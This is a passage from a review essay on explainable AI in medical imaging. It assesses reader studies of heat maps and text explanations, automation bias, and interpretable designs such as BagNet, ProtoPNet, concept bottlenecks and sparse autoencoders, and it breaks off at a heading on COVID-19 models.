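Text alone produced the most automation bias. On films where the AI was wrong, people with only text were 6.2 points less accurate than people with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. When the AI's advice was right but its explanation was poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate than the heat-map group. Both results occurred because people with only text agreed with the AI more often, 67.3 percent of the time compared with an average of 63.8 percent in the other conditions.

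Participants nevertheless liked the text best and ranked the heat map last, below no explanation. They thought the AI with heat maps was 17 percent less accurate than the AI with text, though the two were equally accurate by design. A hospital that followed these doctors' preferences would have chosen the format that made them most likely to accept the AI's errors. The average reading took 36.0 seconds without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map and 43.1 with both.

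These results raise a difficulty for developers who train heat maps to agree with experts' annotations. A poor map helped Kayser's participants when it accompanied wrong advice. The ideal explanation for decision support would look sensible when the model is right and odd when it is wrong. If training makes the map look sensible on every film, including those the model gets wrong, radiologists lose that warning.

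### Geneticists and radiographers

Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, randomly assigned medical geneticists to receive either an AI's predictions alone (18 people) or the predictions with explanations (13 people). Each explanation consisted of a DeepLIFT heat map of the patient's face and scores for the importance of regions such as the eyes and mouth.

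Every participant classified 18 photographs of children, choosing among five genetic syndromes and "unaffected". They answered first without help, then again after seeing the same photograph with the AI's output. The researchers picked photographs so that the AI was right about two in every three. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the first answer to the second, in percentage points.

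| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| AI wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 |
| All photographs | +5.6 | +3.1 |

The explanation appears to have reduced the benefit of right advice by 4.4 points and the harm of wrong advice by 0.8, but both differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. For right advice, the reported test statistic implies that the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 4. Wrong advice clearly harmed both groups. Even specialists, most of them with over ten years' experience, switched from correct answers to the AI's wrong ones, and the heat maps did little or nothing to prevent this.

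The explanations seem to have affected confidence more than choices. When the AI was right, average confidence on a five-point scale rose by 0.41 with explanations and 0.30 without. When it was wrong, confidence fell by 0.15 with explanations and 0.06 without. Less confidence in a wrong answer could still help the patient if it led the geneticist to order a test before acting, but the experiment did not include that step.

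Ud Din and colleagues report that this trial found high satisfaction with the heat maps. Sümer and colleagues themselves write that participants viewed the AI's support positively but were sceptical of the explanations.

This kind of assistance faces a harder test when the AI is often wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that had performed well on images from its own dataset but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. In the study, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers each looked for abnormalities in three sets of arm or hand X-rays. They judged each image first without assistance and again with a heat map, and later received the AI's diagnosis and its confidence.

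The feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, among students, when the patient had an abnormality. Participants' trust in the AI fell during the session, which was reasonable given its performance. The AI gave 12 right answers and nine wrong ones, so feedback helps overall only if the average gain from a right answer is more than three quarters of the average loss from a wrong one. The experiment cannot isolate the heat map's effect on the final answer because all participants saw it before they received the diagnosis.

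### Patients and physicians looking at skin

Patients increasingly use medical AI. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on skin disease, one with 623 lay people and one with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. Participants looked at images with an AI's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heat map, or an explanation written by a large language model.

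The lay participants had to decide whether a mole was cancerous. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that their accuracy improved with every format, mostly because the AI helped them recognise harmless moles. But they improved by deferring to the AI, and they deferred most to text from the language model. This text raised their accuracy when the AI was right, lowered it when the AI was wrong, and made them more confident in their wrong answers. They also found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

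Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe that a wrong prediction hurt lay people's performance more than a right one helped it. The AI improved their performance overall only because it was seldom wrong. This matches the case in the calculation above where $c$ is larger than $g$ and a high $p$ makes up for it. With a weaker model, the same software could leave patients worse off than they would be without AI.

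The physicians had the harder task of giving a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that might explain the patient's condition. The AI's mistakes affected them much less. According to Zewe, they did best with the prediction alone, and the language model's text raised their accuracy less than any other explanation. The preprint's abstract emphasizes that experienced physicians benefited whether or not the AI was right. Both accounts can be true if physicians did better with any version of the AI than without it, and best with the prediction alone.

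Expertise plausibly explains the difference between the groups, and Xu and colleagues favour this explanation. A physician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the AI's reasons to form an opinion. Within the experiments, the people who deferred most to the AI also performed worst without it. However, the two groups did different tasks. A lay person who accepts "cancerous" must give up "harmless", but a physician can add the AI's suggestion to a list without removing her own. Some of the physicians' resilience may therefore come from the form of the answer. Giving both groups the same task would show whether it does.

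### Why text helped radiologists

One trial provides evidence to the contrary. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published patient cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from the language model GPT-4, each in a different format: a short answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

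Radiologists with the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the short answer. The second comparison is the relevant one for whether explanations help, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that gain is 0.3 to 14.2 points.

The two groups received different advice, though. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its accuracy from 75 to 80 percent, a net difference of one case in 20. When the AI was right, radiologists adopted its diagnosis about 90 percent of the time. When it was wrong, they adopted it roughly 30 percent of the time, so at most 70 percent of them could have been right. Changing one case from wrong to right advice would therefore raise accuracy in that case by between 20 and 90 points, or by 1 to 4.5 points over all 20 cases. A considerable part of the 7.2 points could come from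 better advice rather than the explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They still found an advantage for the step-by-step format over the short answer after adjusting statistically for whether the advice and explanation were correct. But when they kept only the cases in which the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group scored 94.0 percent and the short-answer group 89.6 percent, which was not a significant difference. They point out that this restriction removes the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

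They believe that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists to detect the AI's mistakes. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. When the AI was wrong, radiologists adopted its diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and 25.0 or 30.6 percent of the time with the short answer, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. Step-by-step reasoning had its advantage when the AI reached the right diagnosis but explained it badly, with 94.0 percent of the radiologists' answers agreeing with the AI, compared with 81.2 percent for the short answer.

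The trial did not test heat maps, so it cannot show that text is better. But the two could produce different results, because text can supply a medical argument that the reader had not thought of and make specific claims that a radiologist can check against the scan. One patient had a painful blind eye, a mass in the eye socket and multiple growths in the liver. The step-by-step text connected these findings to a diagnosis of eye melanoma that had spread. A heat map over the eye could only have shown where to look, which the case description had already done.

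A reader who can't check those claims can judge them only by how fluent the writing is. This may be why text increased automation bias among lay people and among Kayser's doctors and students, but not clearly among radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience. It doesn't fully explain the results for primary care physicians, who resisted bad advice but gained little from the text. The tasks also differed. Kayser's participants accepted or rejected a single finding, so a persuasive text could do little except make them more likely to accept it, whereas Spitzer's had to write down a diagnosis and could use the AI's argument to reach a different one.

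None of this depends on the text accurately describing how the model reached its decision. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that language models' explanations do not reliably do so.

### In an emergency department

Reader studies leave out the interruptions of real clinical work and the rest of what a doctor knows about the patient. In *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) studied two San Diego emergency departments that began using an AI during the first wave of the pandemic. The software coloured each chest X-ray by the probability of pneumonia at every point and displayed it beside the ordinary film. Over a month, research assistants contacted physicians during their shifts and collected 202 short surveys from 45 of them.

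The physicians agreed in 86 percent of the surveys that the overlay was easy to use. In 41 surveys, or 20 percent, they said it had contributed to their decisions. They could name several kinds of decision, and they named the treatment plan in 12 of these surveys, further tests in 11, the length of the patient's stay in the department in 11, and the final diagnosis in six.

Ud Din and colleagues describe this deployment as evidence that emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses, and contrast it with more favourable experimental results. The original paper does not support that description. In six surveys, physicians reported a contribution to the final diagnosis. Several physicians said they had ordered a coronavirus test because of the overlay, and some of those tests were positive. Others mentioned subtle cloudy areas they had missed at first.

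The paper also does not show that the overlay improved diagnosis, because Carlile and colleagues had no comparison group and did not record what physicians thought before they saw the colours. "Contributed" could mean that the overlay changed a physician's mind or that it confirmed what she already believed. Physicians could also decline the survey, so enthusiasts or critics may have answered more often. Carlile and colleagues present the results as a source of hypotheses for a randomised trial.

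The deployment is also a poor test of explanations because the coloured overlay was itself the AI's prediction. Ud Din and colleagues call it a Grad-CAM heat map, but it came from a segmentation network, which is built to estimate the probability of disease at each point. The physicians received no separate answer for the map to explain, so even a large and well-measured effect would have been an effect of the AI's advice rather than of an explanation.

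Ud Din and colleagues also call this the only prospective deployment in their review, although they classify four studies that way. In one of the others, an AI that graded narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound and gave explanations was associated with significantly better diagnosis at three centres. In another, 46 clinicians at six hospitals rated explanations of fetal growth scans, and found those based on outlines of anatomical structures useful 72.4 percent of the time. Better diagnosis is stronger evidence that explanations help than a usefulness rating is, but only if some clinicians received the same advice without an explanation.

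### Evidence for and against

Part of the problem may be that most explanations support a single answer. If the AI says "pneumonia" and the heat map colours the cloudy patch, the radiologist sees evidence for pneumonia but none against it. Cabitza and colleagues tried a "judicial protocol", in which clinicians receive one explanation for a diagnosis and one against it. For the chest film, the explanation for pneumonia might be the cloudy patch, and the explanation against it might be an identical patch on last year's film. According to Ud Din and colleagues, ten clinicians made more accurate diagnoses with this protocol than with a standard single prediction, and their trust better matched the AI's reliability.

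In an earlier experiment, the same group showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of a heat map, so that they had to make the comparison themselves. Accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent, and specialists benefited most clearly. These two experiments produced the only positive results for safety in the review. The results are encouraging, but the experiments involved few people and came from one research group testing its own designs.

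Offering alternatives does not by itself keep experts from adopting a wrong answer. In the radiology trial, the ranked list gave five possible diagnoses with a reason for each. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still adopted it 63.3 percent of the time if the explanation was correct and 80.0 percent of the time if it was not, at least twice as often as with the other formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so readers stop looking for a sixth possibility. A ranking also shows which answer the AI prefers. In the judicial protocol, by contrast, clinicians see an argument against each answer and have to decide between the answers.

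A simpler way to encourage independent judgement is to have clinicians make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. In the dermatology experiments, both lay people and physicians did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own diagnosis. The researchers propose that the AI suggest other conditions to consider after users have given a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which early suggestions improved doctors' accuracy, while suggestions made after the doctor had formed a hypothesis had little effect. Both findings may arise because people who see the AI's answer first follow it more often, which helps them when it is right and harms them when it is wrong. The better order would then depend, as with the explanation itself, on how often the AI is right.

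## Models designed to be interpretable

Many of the explanations in these trials were post-hoc, and nobody could be sure they were faithful to the model. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should instead build models that people can follow. She warns that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm.

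### The case against explaining black boxes

A black box, as Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, use the term, is a formula that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. An interpretable model obeys constraints, chosen for its domain, that make it easier to understand. In a typical set-up, a program looks for the model $f$ that minimises

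$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathrm{Loss}(f,z_i)+C\cdot\mathrm{Penalty}(f)$$

where the $z_i$ are the training examples, the penalty measures how hard the model is to interpret, and $C$ sets how much that matters relative to accuracy.

Their main complaint is that explanations can be false. They give the example of COMPAS, secret software that American courts use to predict reoffending. They write that journalists at ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS, found that race was important in the approximation, and wrongly concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race beyond its link with age and criminal history. An interpretable model would have settled the question, but it would not necessarily have made anyone trust the software, since seeing how a model works can also give people reason to reject it.

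Rudin and colleagues reject the common objection that interpretable models are less accurate. They argue that no scientific evidence shows a general trade-off, and that developers who understand a model find faults in their data and improve it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most developers never try to build an interpretable model, and questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. The case for interpretable models is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, where simple models often predict as well as complicated ones. For images, Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks currently have the advantage, and they propose using interpretable neural networks.

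That concession weakens the contrast with black boxes. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models, in which a person can follow the whole calculation, from partially interpretable ones. Interpretable image networks are only partially interpretable, because millions of parameters still turn the pixels into whatever the radiologist reads. Such networks are also hard to build, and a hospital that has bought a finished model cannot rebuild it.

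Rudin and colleagues argue that test results can mislead, against the view that a hospital needs only correct diagnoses and can test for those without understanding the model. They cite an embryo-selection model whose AUROC was inflated because the test included many obvious cases. They also point out that a model may fail when the patients or equipment change, and that such failures are harder to notice and correct if nobody knows how the model works.

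Their paper lists ten unsolved technical problems, three of which directly concern images. One is case-based reasoning, in which a network compares a new image with stored examples. Another is supervised disentanglement, which means making each part of a network's internal representation stand for one concept that people have labelled. The third, unsupervised disentanglement, has the same aim but uses no labels.

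### Adding up evidence from small patches

BagNet, a design that fits none of the three neatly, makes the heat map part of the calculation. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of it to detect diabetic retinopathy. The network divides a retinal photograph of 512 by 512 pixels into about 3,600 overlapping patches, each 33 by 33 pixels and placed eight pixels apart. It gives each patch a score for disease and a score for health, using only that patch. It then averages each set of scores and converts the two averages into a probability. During training, a penalty on the size of the scores (the role of $C$ in the formula above) pushes most of them toward zero.

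Suppose a photograph had only four patches, with disease scores of 9, 1, 0 and −2 and health scores of 1 each. The averages are 2 and 1, and the probability of disease depends on the difference:

$$P(\text{disease})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-1)}}\approx 0.73$$

If the patch that scored 9 had scored 0, the disease average would have been −0.25 and the probability 0.22. Calculating this requires no attribution method or baseline. If the network relied on a hospital's marker in the corner of a chest film, that reliance would have to appear in the scores of the patches in that corner.

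Because a deep network computes each patch's score, the map does not show what the network found inside the patch. A patch that scores 0 might score 9 after a small change, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues on the limits of what attributions reveal about a model's behaviour still applies to the map.

Readers may also see only part of the sum. Djoumessi and colleagues showed them boxes around at most 12 patches. If those 12 had disease scores of 50 each and the other 3,588 had 0.5 each, the boxes would account for 600 points out of 2,394, or about a quarter. A shortcut that affects the whole picture, such as its exposure, could contribute to the other three quarters without readers seeing it. The penalty discourages this, and developers can easily calculate how much of the total the boxes contain.

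### What the retinal network gained and lost

Djoumessi and colleagues describe the BagNet's performance as comparable to that of a ResNet-50, a standard black-box network. On 6,956 test photographs, accuracy was close, at 90.6 percent for the BagNet and 91.4 percent for the ResNet. But the AUROC was 0.904 for the BagNet and 0.935 for the ResNet, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. The BagNet detected 70.9 percent of the diseased eyes and the ResNet 76.5 percent, a difference of about 100 photographs, although the BagNet raised about 50 fewer false alarms. On ten datasets from other sources, the BagNet had the higher AUROC on four and the lower on six. The interpretable network therefore performed slightly worse overall, but these results do not establish a general trade-off between interpretability and performance.

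To see whether the boxes contained signs of disease, three ophthalmologists marked the lesions on 65 photographs. Overall, 96 percent of the boxes contained a marked lesion, with 97 percent in moderate disease and 78 percent in mild disease. For boxes drawn from Guided Backprop maps of the ResNet, the figure was 66 percent. This comparison changes both the network and the explanation method, and Guided Backprop was a weak baseline because it had failed the scrambling test.

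The 96 percent is more informative than a similar score for a post-hoc map would be. A BagNet map is an exact record of the patch scores, so a box on healthy tissue means that the network found evidence there, not that the map is wrong. Comparing the map with annotations, which is normally a test of plausibility, therefore tests the model. Djoumessi and colleagues used the map in this way when they showed two clinicians 30 photographs that the network had confidently misclassified as diseased. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities of the kind retinopathy causes, but these were too few or too slight for a diagnosis.

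The design suits early retinopathy because the disease first appears as small, separate spots. Djoumessi and colleagues warn that the design may explain advanced disease poorly, because lesions then cover much of the retina. An enlarged heart would be even harder to explain this way, because it is judged by the heart's size relative to the chest.

### Six ophthalmologists with and without boxes

Six ophthalmologists, three of whom had co-written the paper, then judged whether photographs showed retinopathy. They did so unaided, with the network's prediction and confidence, and with the boxes as well. Each of these three conditions had 60 photographs, divided equally among healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network was right on 75 percent of each group. The table gives the ophthalmologists' accuracy; the figures for moderate disease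 are derived from the other rows.

| Photographs | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Moderate disease | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| All | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the prediction, as it did for the neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours. The boxes added 2.8 percentage points, or ten more correct readings out of 360. Someone who copied the network's predictions would have scored 75 percent.

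Djoumessi and colleagues emphasise mild disease, where readers improved significantly over working alone only when they had the boxes. But the comparison that isolates the effect of the boxes, 61.7 versus 73.3 percent, did not show a significant difference ($p=0.13$). The gap is large enough to justify a bigger trial, preferably with no authors among the readers.

They also report that the boxes significantly improved accuracy when the network was right ($p<0.0001$), which is hard to reconcile with the totals. If the boxes made no difference when the network was wrong, all ten extra correct readings fall among the 270 on which it was right. That is a gain of less than four percentage points, too small for such a low $p$-value.

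The researchers found no significant effect of the network's advice when it was wrong, and they conclude that its errors did not harm the readers' decisions. But each condition had only 90 such readings, so a loss of ten points could easily have gone undetected.

The clearest effect was on speed. Readers took 15.2 seconds per photograph alone, 15.9 with the prediction and 11.7 with the boxes. Practice might explain part of the gain if they completed the tasks in that order, but they were no faster on the second task than on the first. Heat maps had slowed readers down in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues. Boxes around a few tiny spots probably save time by shortening the search, while a large coloured area over a lung does not shorten it.

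*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports a similar pattern among ten clinicians who estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images per stage. A model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations brought it to 14.3 days, which was not a significant change. The analysis treated each stage as if it had different participants, though the same ten clinicians took part in all of them. A test that compared each clinician's own results across stages would probably have been better able to detect a small benefit.

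### Matching stored examples

ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Rudin and others introduced in 2019, is the best-known attempt at case-based reasoning with images. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of cells, each described by a list of numbers $z$. For each class, the model also stores several prototypes $p$, which are lists of the same length. Training replaces each prototype with the nearest list from a training image of its class, so that the prototype corresponds to part of a real image.

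For a new image, the model measures how far every cell is from every prototype, keeps the best match for each prototype, and adds the matches together using weights $w$:

$$s_p=\max_{z}\,\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon}\qquad\qquad y_c=\sum_p w_{cp}\,s_p$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, while a squared distance of 4 gives 0.2. If a model has three pneumonia prototypes, each with a weight of 1, and a chest film matches one closely and the others poorly, the film's pneumonia score is 4.6 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 5.0. The radiologist sees the matched part of the film beside the stored example, and the number of points the match contributed.

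The points are faithful by construction, because the model computes its answer only from them. The pictures beside them are less reliable. The model calculates similarity from lists of numbers, and two patches of an X-ray can have similar lists for a reason that no radiologist would guess. The radiologist may see two cloudy patches while the network responds to the edge of a rib that crosses both. In Hesse and colleagues' experiment with artificial birds, only about half of the matched patches touched the same part of the bird as their prototype.

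The marked location can also be wrong. A BagNet score depends on a window 33 pixels wide, but a cell in an ordinary deep network's feature grid draws on a much wider area, sometimes the whole image. ProtoPNet marks the region by enlarging its grid of similarities to the size of the image, much as Grad-CAM does with its map, so pixels outside the marked region may have produced the match.

Developers can test both assumptions by editing the film. If they cover everything outside the marked region and the similarity falls from 4.6 to 1, most of the evidence was outside that region. If the similarity stays at 4.6 when they remove the cloudiness but falls sharply when they remove the rib, "cloudy patch" was the wrong name for the prototype. A fall in similarity is weaker evidence than no change, because edited films differ from those the network was trained on and the editing itself could cause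 the fall.

Djoumessi and colleagues say that prototype networks are difficult to use for diseases with many small, scattered lesions, and that they are not straightforward to interpret. One likely reason is that the formula takes a maximum, so a retina with ten tiny haemorrhages gets the same score from a haemorrhage prototype as a retina with one, although the number matters for grading the disease.

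Case-based reasoning has produced networks that classify photographs well and show their comparisons, but researchers must test each model to find out whether people understand those comparisons correctly. Readable comparisons do not protect against mistakes, since prototypes can also make clinicians more confident in wrong predictions.

### Passing the answer through concepts

A concept bottleneck is a form of supervised disentanglement. One part of the model converts the image into scores for concepts that experts have defined, and another part predicts the answer from those scores alone. For a breast tumour, the concepts might be "irregular margin" and "shadow behind the mass". An expert who disagrees with a score can change it and see what the model then predicts. Ud Din and colleagues found that clinicians tend to like explanations in their own vocabulary.

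The model computes its answer from the scores, so the link between them is faithful by construction, but the scores may contain more information than their names suggest, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose one part of a model scores each chest film from 0 to 1 for "cloudy patch", a second part uses that score to predict pneumonia, and the developers train both parts together. The first part could learn to output 0.90 for a cloudy film without the hospital's marker and 0.94 for a cloudy film with it. The second part could then learn to predict pneumonia only above 0.92. A radiologist would read both scores as "definitely cloudy", but the prediction would depend on the marker.

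Rounding every score to yes or no would remove this leak, and the resulting loss of accuracy would give a rough estimate of its size. It is only rough because rounding also discards legitimate information about how cloudy the lung is. Another test replaces the model's scores with experts' judgements. If the second part of the model predicts better from the model's scores than from the experts' judgements, the scores probably contain information beyond the named concepts.

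*Explainable fetal ultrasound quality assessment with progressive concept bottleneck models* (2022) adds a visual stage. The model checks whether a sonographer has captured a standard plane, the exact view needed to measure a fetus's head, abdomen or thigh bone. An "observer" outlines the anatomical structures, a "conceiver" turns the outlines into scores for properties such as symmetry, and a "predictor" uses the scores to decide whether the view is good enough. In the researchers' experiments, this design beat both ordinary classifiers and earlier concept bottlenecks, which supports Rudin's position on accuracy. However, people have to outline structures in the training images, which adds annotation work.

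### Danish clinicians judge the concepts

In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) developed a modified version with images from 17 Danish hospitals. They trained each stage on its own target, so training did not directly reward the networks that produced the concept scores for encoding extra information about the final answer. Some leakage is still possible, since a score can reflect anything that correlates with its concept. The predictor is a small neural network rather than a weighted sum, so the scores do not show how it combined them.

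The reported accuracy of 96.3 percent makes the model look better than it is, for much the same reason as in the embryo example. Almost two thirds of the images in the whole collection were background views such as the spine or placenta, which the model recognised perfectly. When it labelled a view of the head as a standard plane, it was right only 57 percent of the time.

Two experts who checked the model's explanations on 120 images agreed with the outlines in 83.3 percent of cases and with the concept scores in 74.2 percent. A wrong score in a concept bottleneck can still be a faithful explanation, because the model based its answer on it. If the model rejects a good view because it scored the symmetry too low, a sonographer can see the mistake. But the clinicians in this study could not correct a score and see how the answer changed, which Bashir and colleagues list as a limitation.

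A separate group of 46 clinicians from six hospitals looked at 12 images with outlines and concept scores. They called the concept scores useful in 75 percent of their votes, and Ud Din and colleagues reported their verdict on the outlines. According to the paper, obstetricians were more likely than experts or trainees to find both kinds of explanation useful. But in its table, experts found the concept scores useful most often, at 80.1 percent, compared with 77.7 percent for obstetricians and 66.7 percent for trainees.

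Participants found the feedback less useful on poor images, the ones a sonographer needs to correct. They also judged still images, whereas sonographers work with moving ones. Shi and colleagues note that a heat map can look anatomically sensible on one stored ultrasound frame and change on the next, and the same could happen to concept scores. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the model improved scans or patient outcomes.

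The next step is to test performance in a trial. *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (2024) describes a pilot in which clinicians used the fetal model in a working clinic, partly to prepare for randomised trials. One such trial, listed on the clinical trials website DecenTrialz, is recruiting 92 clinicians under Rigshospitalet, a Copenhagen hospital that also took part in the study by Bashir and colleagues. It will test whether AI feedback with explanations improves the interpretation of ultrasound measurements of blood flow. To isolate the effect of the explanations, the control group would need the same feedback without them.

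### Concepts as an input instead of a bottleneck

A model can use experts' concepts without computing its answer from them alone. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IBUS, a system that takes an ultrasound image and a radiologist's description of the lump in terms from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging. The network combines the image and the description, then predicts the probability of cancer and suggests a BI-RADS risk grade by finding similar past cases.

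The words affect the system's predictions. When the researchers retrained it without the terms for the lump's margin, its AUROC on outside data fell by about 5 percent, to 0.781. In one malignant case, deleting the word "indistinct" lowered the predicted probability of cancer by 0.744. But the image can also affect the prediction without going through the named concepts, so the system lacks the guarantee of a concept bottleneck.

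Eight radiologists diagnosed 300 cases alone and, more than two weeks later, again with IBUS. They detected 67.9 percent of the cancers without it and 74.0 percent with it, while the share of benign lumps they recognised barely changed (83.0 and 83.6 percent). They always worked alone first, and no condition offered the predictions without the explanations, so the study does not isolate the effect of the explanations. IBUS based its predictions on each radiologist's description, so its second opinion was not fully independent. A radiologist who mistakes a blurred margin for a sharp one could receive advice that repeats the mistake.

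The suggested grades look weaker than the diagnoses. Averaged over the grades, the system's first suggestion was right 28.5 percent of the time, and the right grade was among its top five 83.4 percent of the time. Five of the six grades picked at random would include the right one 83.3 percent of the time.

Readers also saw a class activation map, a heat map closely related to Grad-CAM, and judged whether it covered the area on which they had based their own diagnosis. Zhong and colleagues write that readers changed their risk grades only when they considered the map clinically relevant. They suggest that this might protect readers from relying on bad advice, but individual cases in the appendix suggest otherwise.

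In one of them, IBUS correctly classified a lump as malignant after all eight radiologists had called it benign. Seven thought the map highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their benign diagnosis. In another, IBUS wrongly classified a benign lump as malignant. Six radiologists thought the map highlighted the wrong region, and six kept the correct diagnosis. In both cases, most of the radiologists saw a prediction of cancer with a map that looked wrong to them, but rejecting the prediction was a mistake only in the first.

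In a third case, all eight readers thought the map was in the wrong place, but four junior radiologists changed their assessments from benign to malignant, and IBUS was right. Readers raised their grades in this case too, which contradicts the main text's claim about when they did so. Elsewhere, the appendix reports "few" grade changes, rather than none, with the worst-rated maps. The researchers picked these cases as examples, so the cases do not show how often each outcome occurs.

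The design may help explain why a sound prediction can come with an odd map. IBUS also uses the radiologist's words, and a heat map over the image cannot show that "indistinct" raised the probability of cancer. Calling a model interpretable does not guarantee that every picture it produces is faithful, so the map shown to these readers needs the same tests as a map from a black box.

### Naming features that nobody specified

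Concept bottlenecks require someone to choose the concepts and label them in advance. Unsupervised disentanglement tries to find meaningful features in the network's own internal numbers. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the numbers $h$ from one layer of the model being studied. It rewrites them as a longer list $a$ in which nearly all entries are zero for any given image, then tries to rebuild the original numbers using a table of patterns $D$:

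$$\min\ \lVert h-Da\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

Because few entries are active at once, each may stand for something simpler than the original numbers did. An expert can name an entry by looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

The name given to an entry is only a hypothesis about what activates it. Suppose the 20 chest films with the highest values for one entry all show fluid around the lung, and a radiologist names the entry "fluid". But half of all the films that activate it might show a drainage tube and no fluid. The top 20 would still fit the name because patients with a lot of fluid usually have a tube. A second radiologist who knows only the name could test it by predicting which films in a new set will activate the entry. If she is correct about half the time on films with tubes and no fluid, the name is misleading.

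Even if an expert can name a feature well, the model may not use it. To test this, developers can set the feature's entry to zero, rebuild the layer's numbers and see whether the diagnosis changes. They also have to check how much the rebuilding alone changes the model's answers, because the features given to the expert leave out anything the sparse autoencoder fails to reproduce.

Of the three image problems on Rudin's list, learning features without labels leaves the most work for after training. A prototype comes with a picture, and a concept score comes with a definition that experts agreed on beforehand. A feature found without labels has neither, and it may not match any term radiologists use. In that case, it could be an artefact of the scanner, a mixture of several things, or a sign of disease that radiologists have not learned to look for.

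## Explanations that point to something experts did not know

A network can sometimes extract information from a medical image that experts cannot. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, trained a network that distinguished men's retinas from women's with an AUROC of 0.94, a task ophthalmologists are not trained to do. An explanation of such a model may point to something that no textbook mentions. Comparing the explanation with a reference annotation does not help, because a real discovery would count as an error.

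### Three readings of a surprising explanation

Suppose the heat maps for the chest X-ray model highlight the collarbones on many films that the model labels as pneumonia. Radiologists don't use the collarbones to diagnose pneumonia. The maps may be faulty, and the model may not respond to the collarbones. The model may instead be using their position as a shortcut, since collarbones tend to appear higher on portable films, which hospitals take of their sickest patients. Or the collarbones may show a real sign of pneumonia that radiologists have overlooked.

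Before researchers can test a visual explanation, someone has to turn it into a claim about the domain, such as "the collarbones sit higher on the films of patients with pneumonia". Researchers can then test the claim by altering films, changing the source of the data, or measuring collarbones in new patients.

| Test | Faulty map | Shortcut | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the collarbones on a film and rerun the model | Score changes no more than after a random edit | Score changes | Score changes |
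| Run the model at hospitals with other procedures | Says little about the map | Accuracy usually falls | Accuracy mostly holds |
| Measure collarbones in new patients, comparing only films taken the same way | Says little about the map | No link with pneumonia | Link with pneumonia |

Changing the data source is the least conclusive of these tests. Accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres, in which moving a model to another manufacturer's scanners or another protocol lowered the AUROC by 0.05 on average. Accuracy can also stay the same when the model uses a shortcut, if the new hospital follows the same practices as the old one.

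Measuring the feature in new patients can also mislead if the comparison doesn't account for how the films were made. The following example uses 1,000 imaginary patients at a new hospital.

| Type of film | Collarbones | Patients | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | High | 160 | 96 (60%) |
| Portable | Low | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Standard | High | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Standard | Low | 720 | 72 (10%) |

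Overall, 43 percent of the patients with high collarbones have pneumonia, compared with 13 percent of the others, but the position of the collarbones makes no difference among films of the same type. A researcher who looked only at the overall percentages could mistake the difference for a discovery.

### COVID-19 models that recognised the hospital

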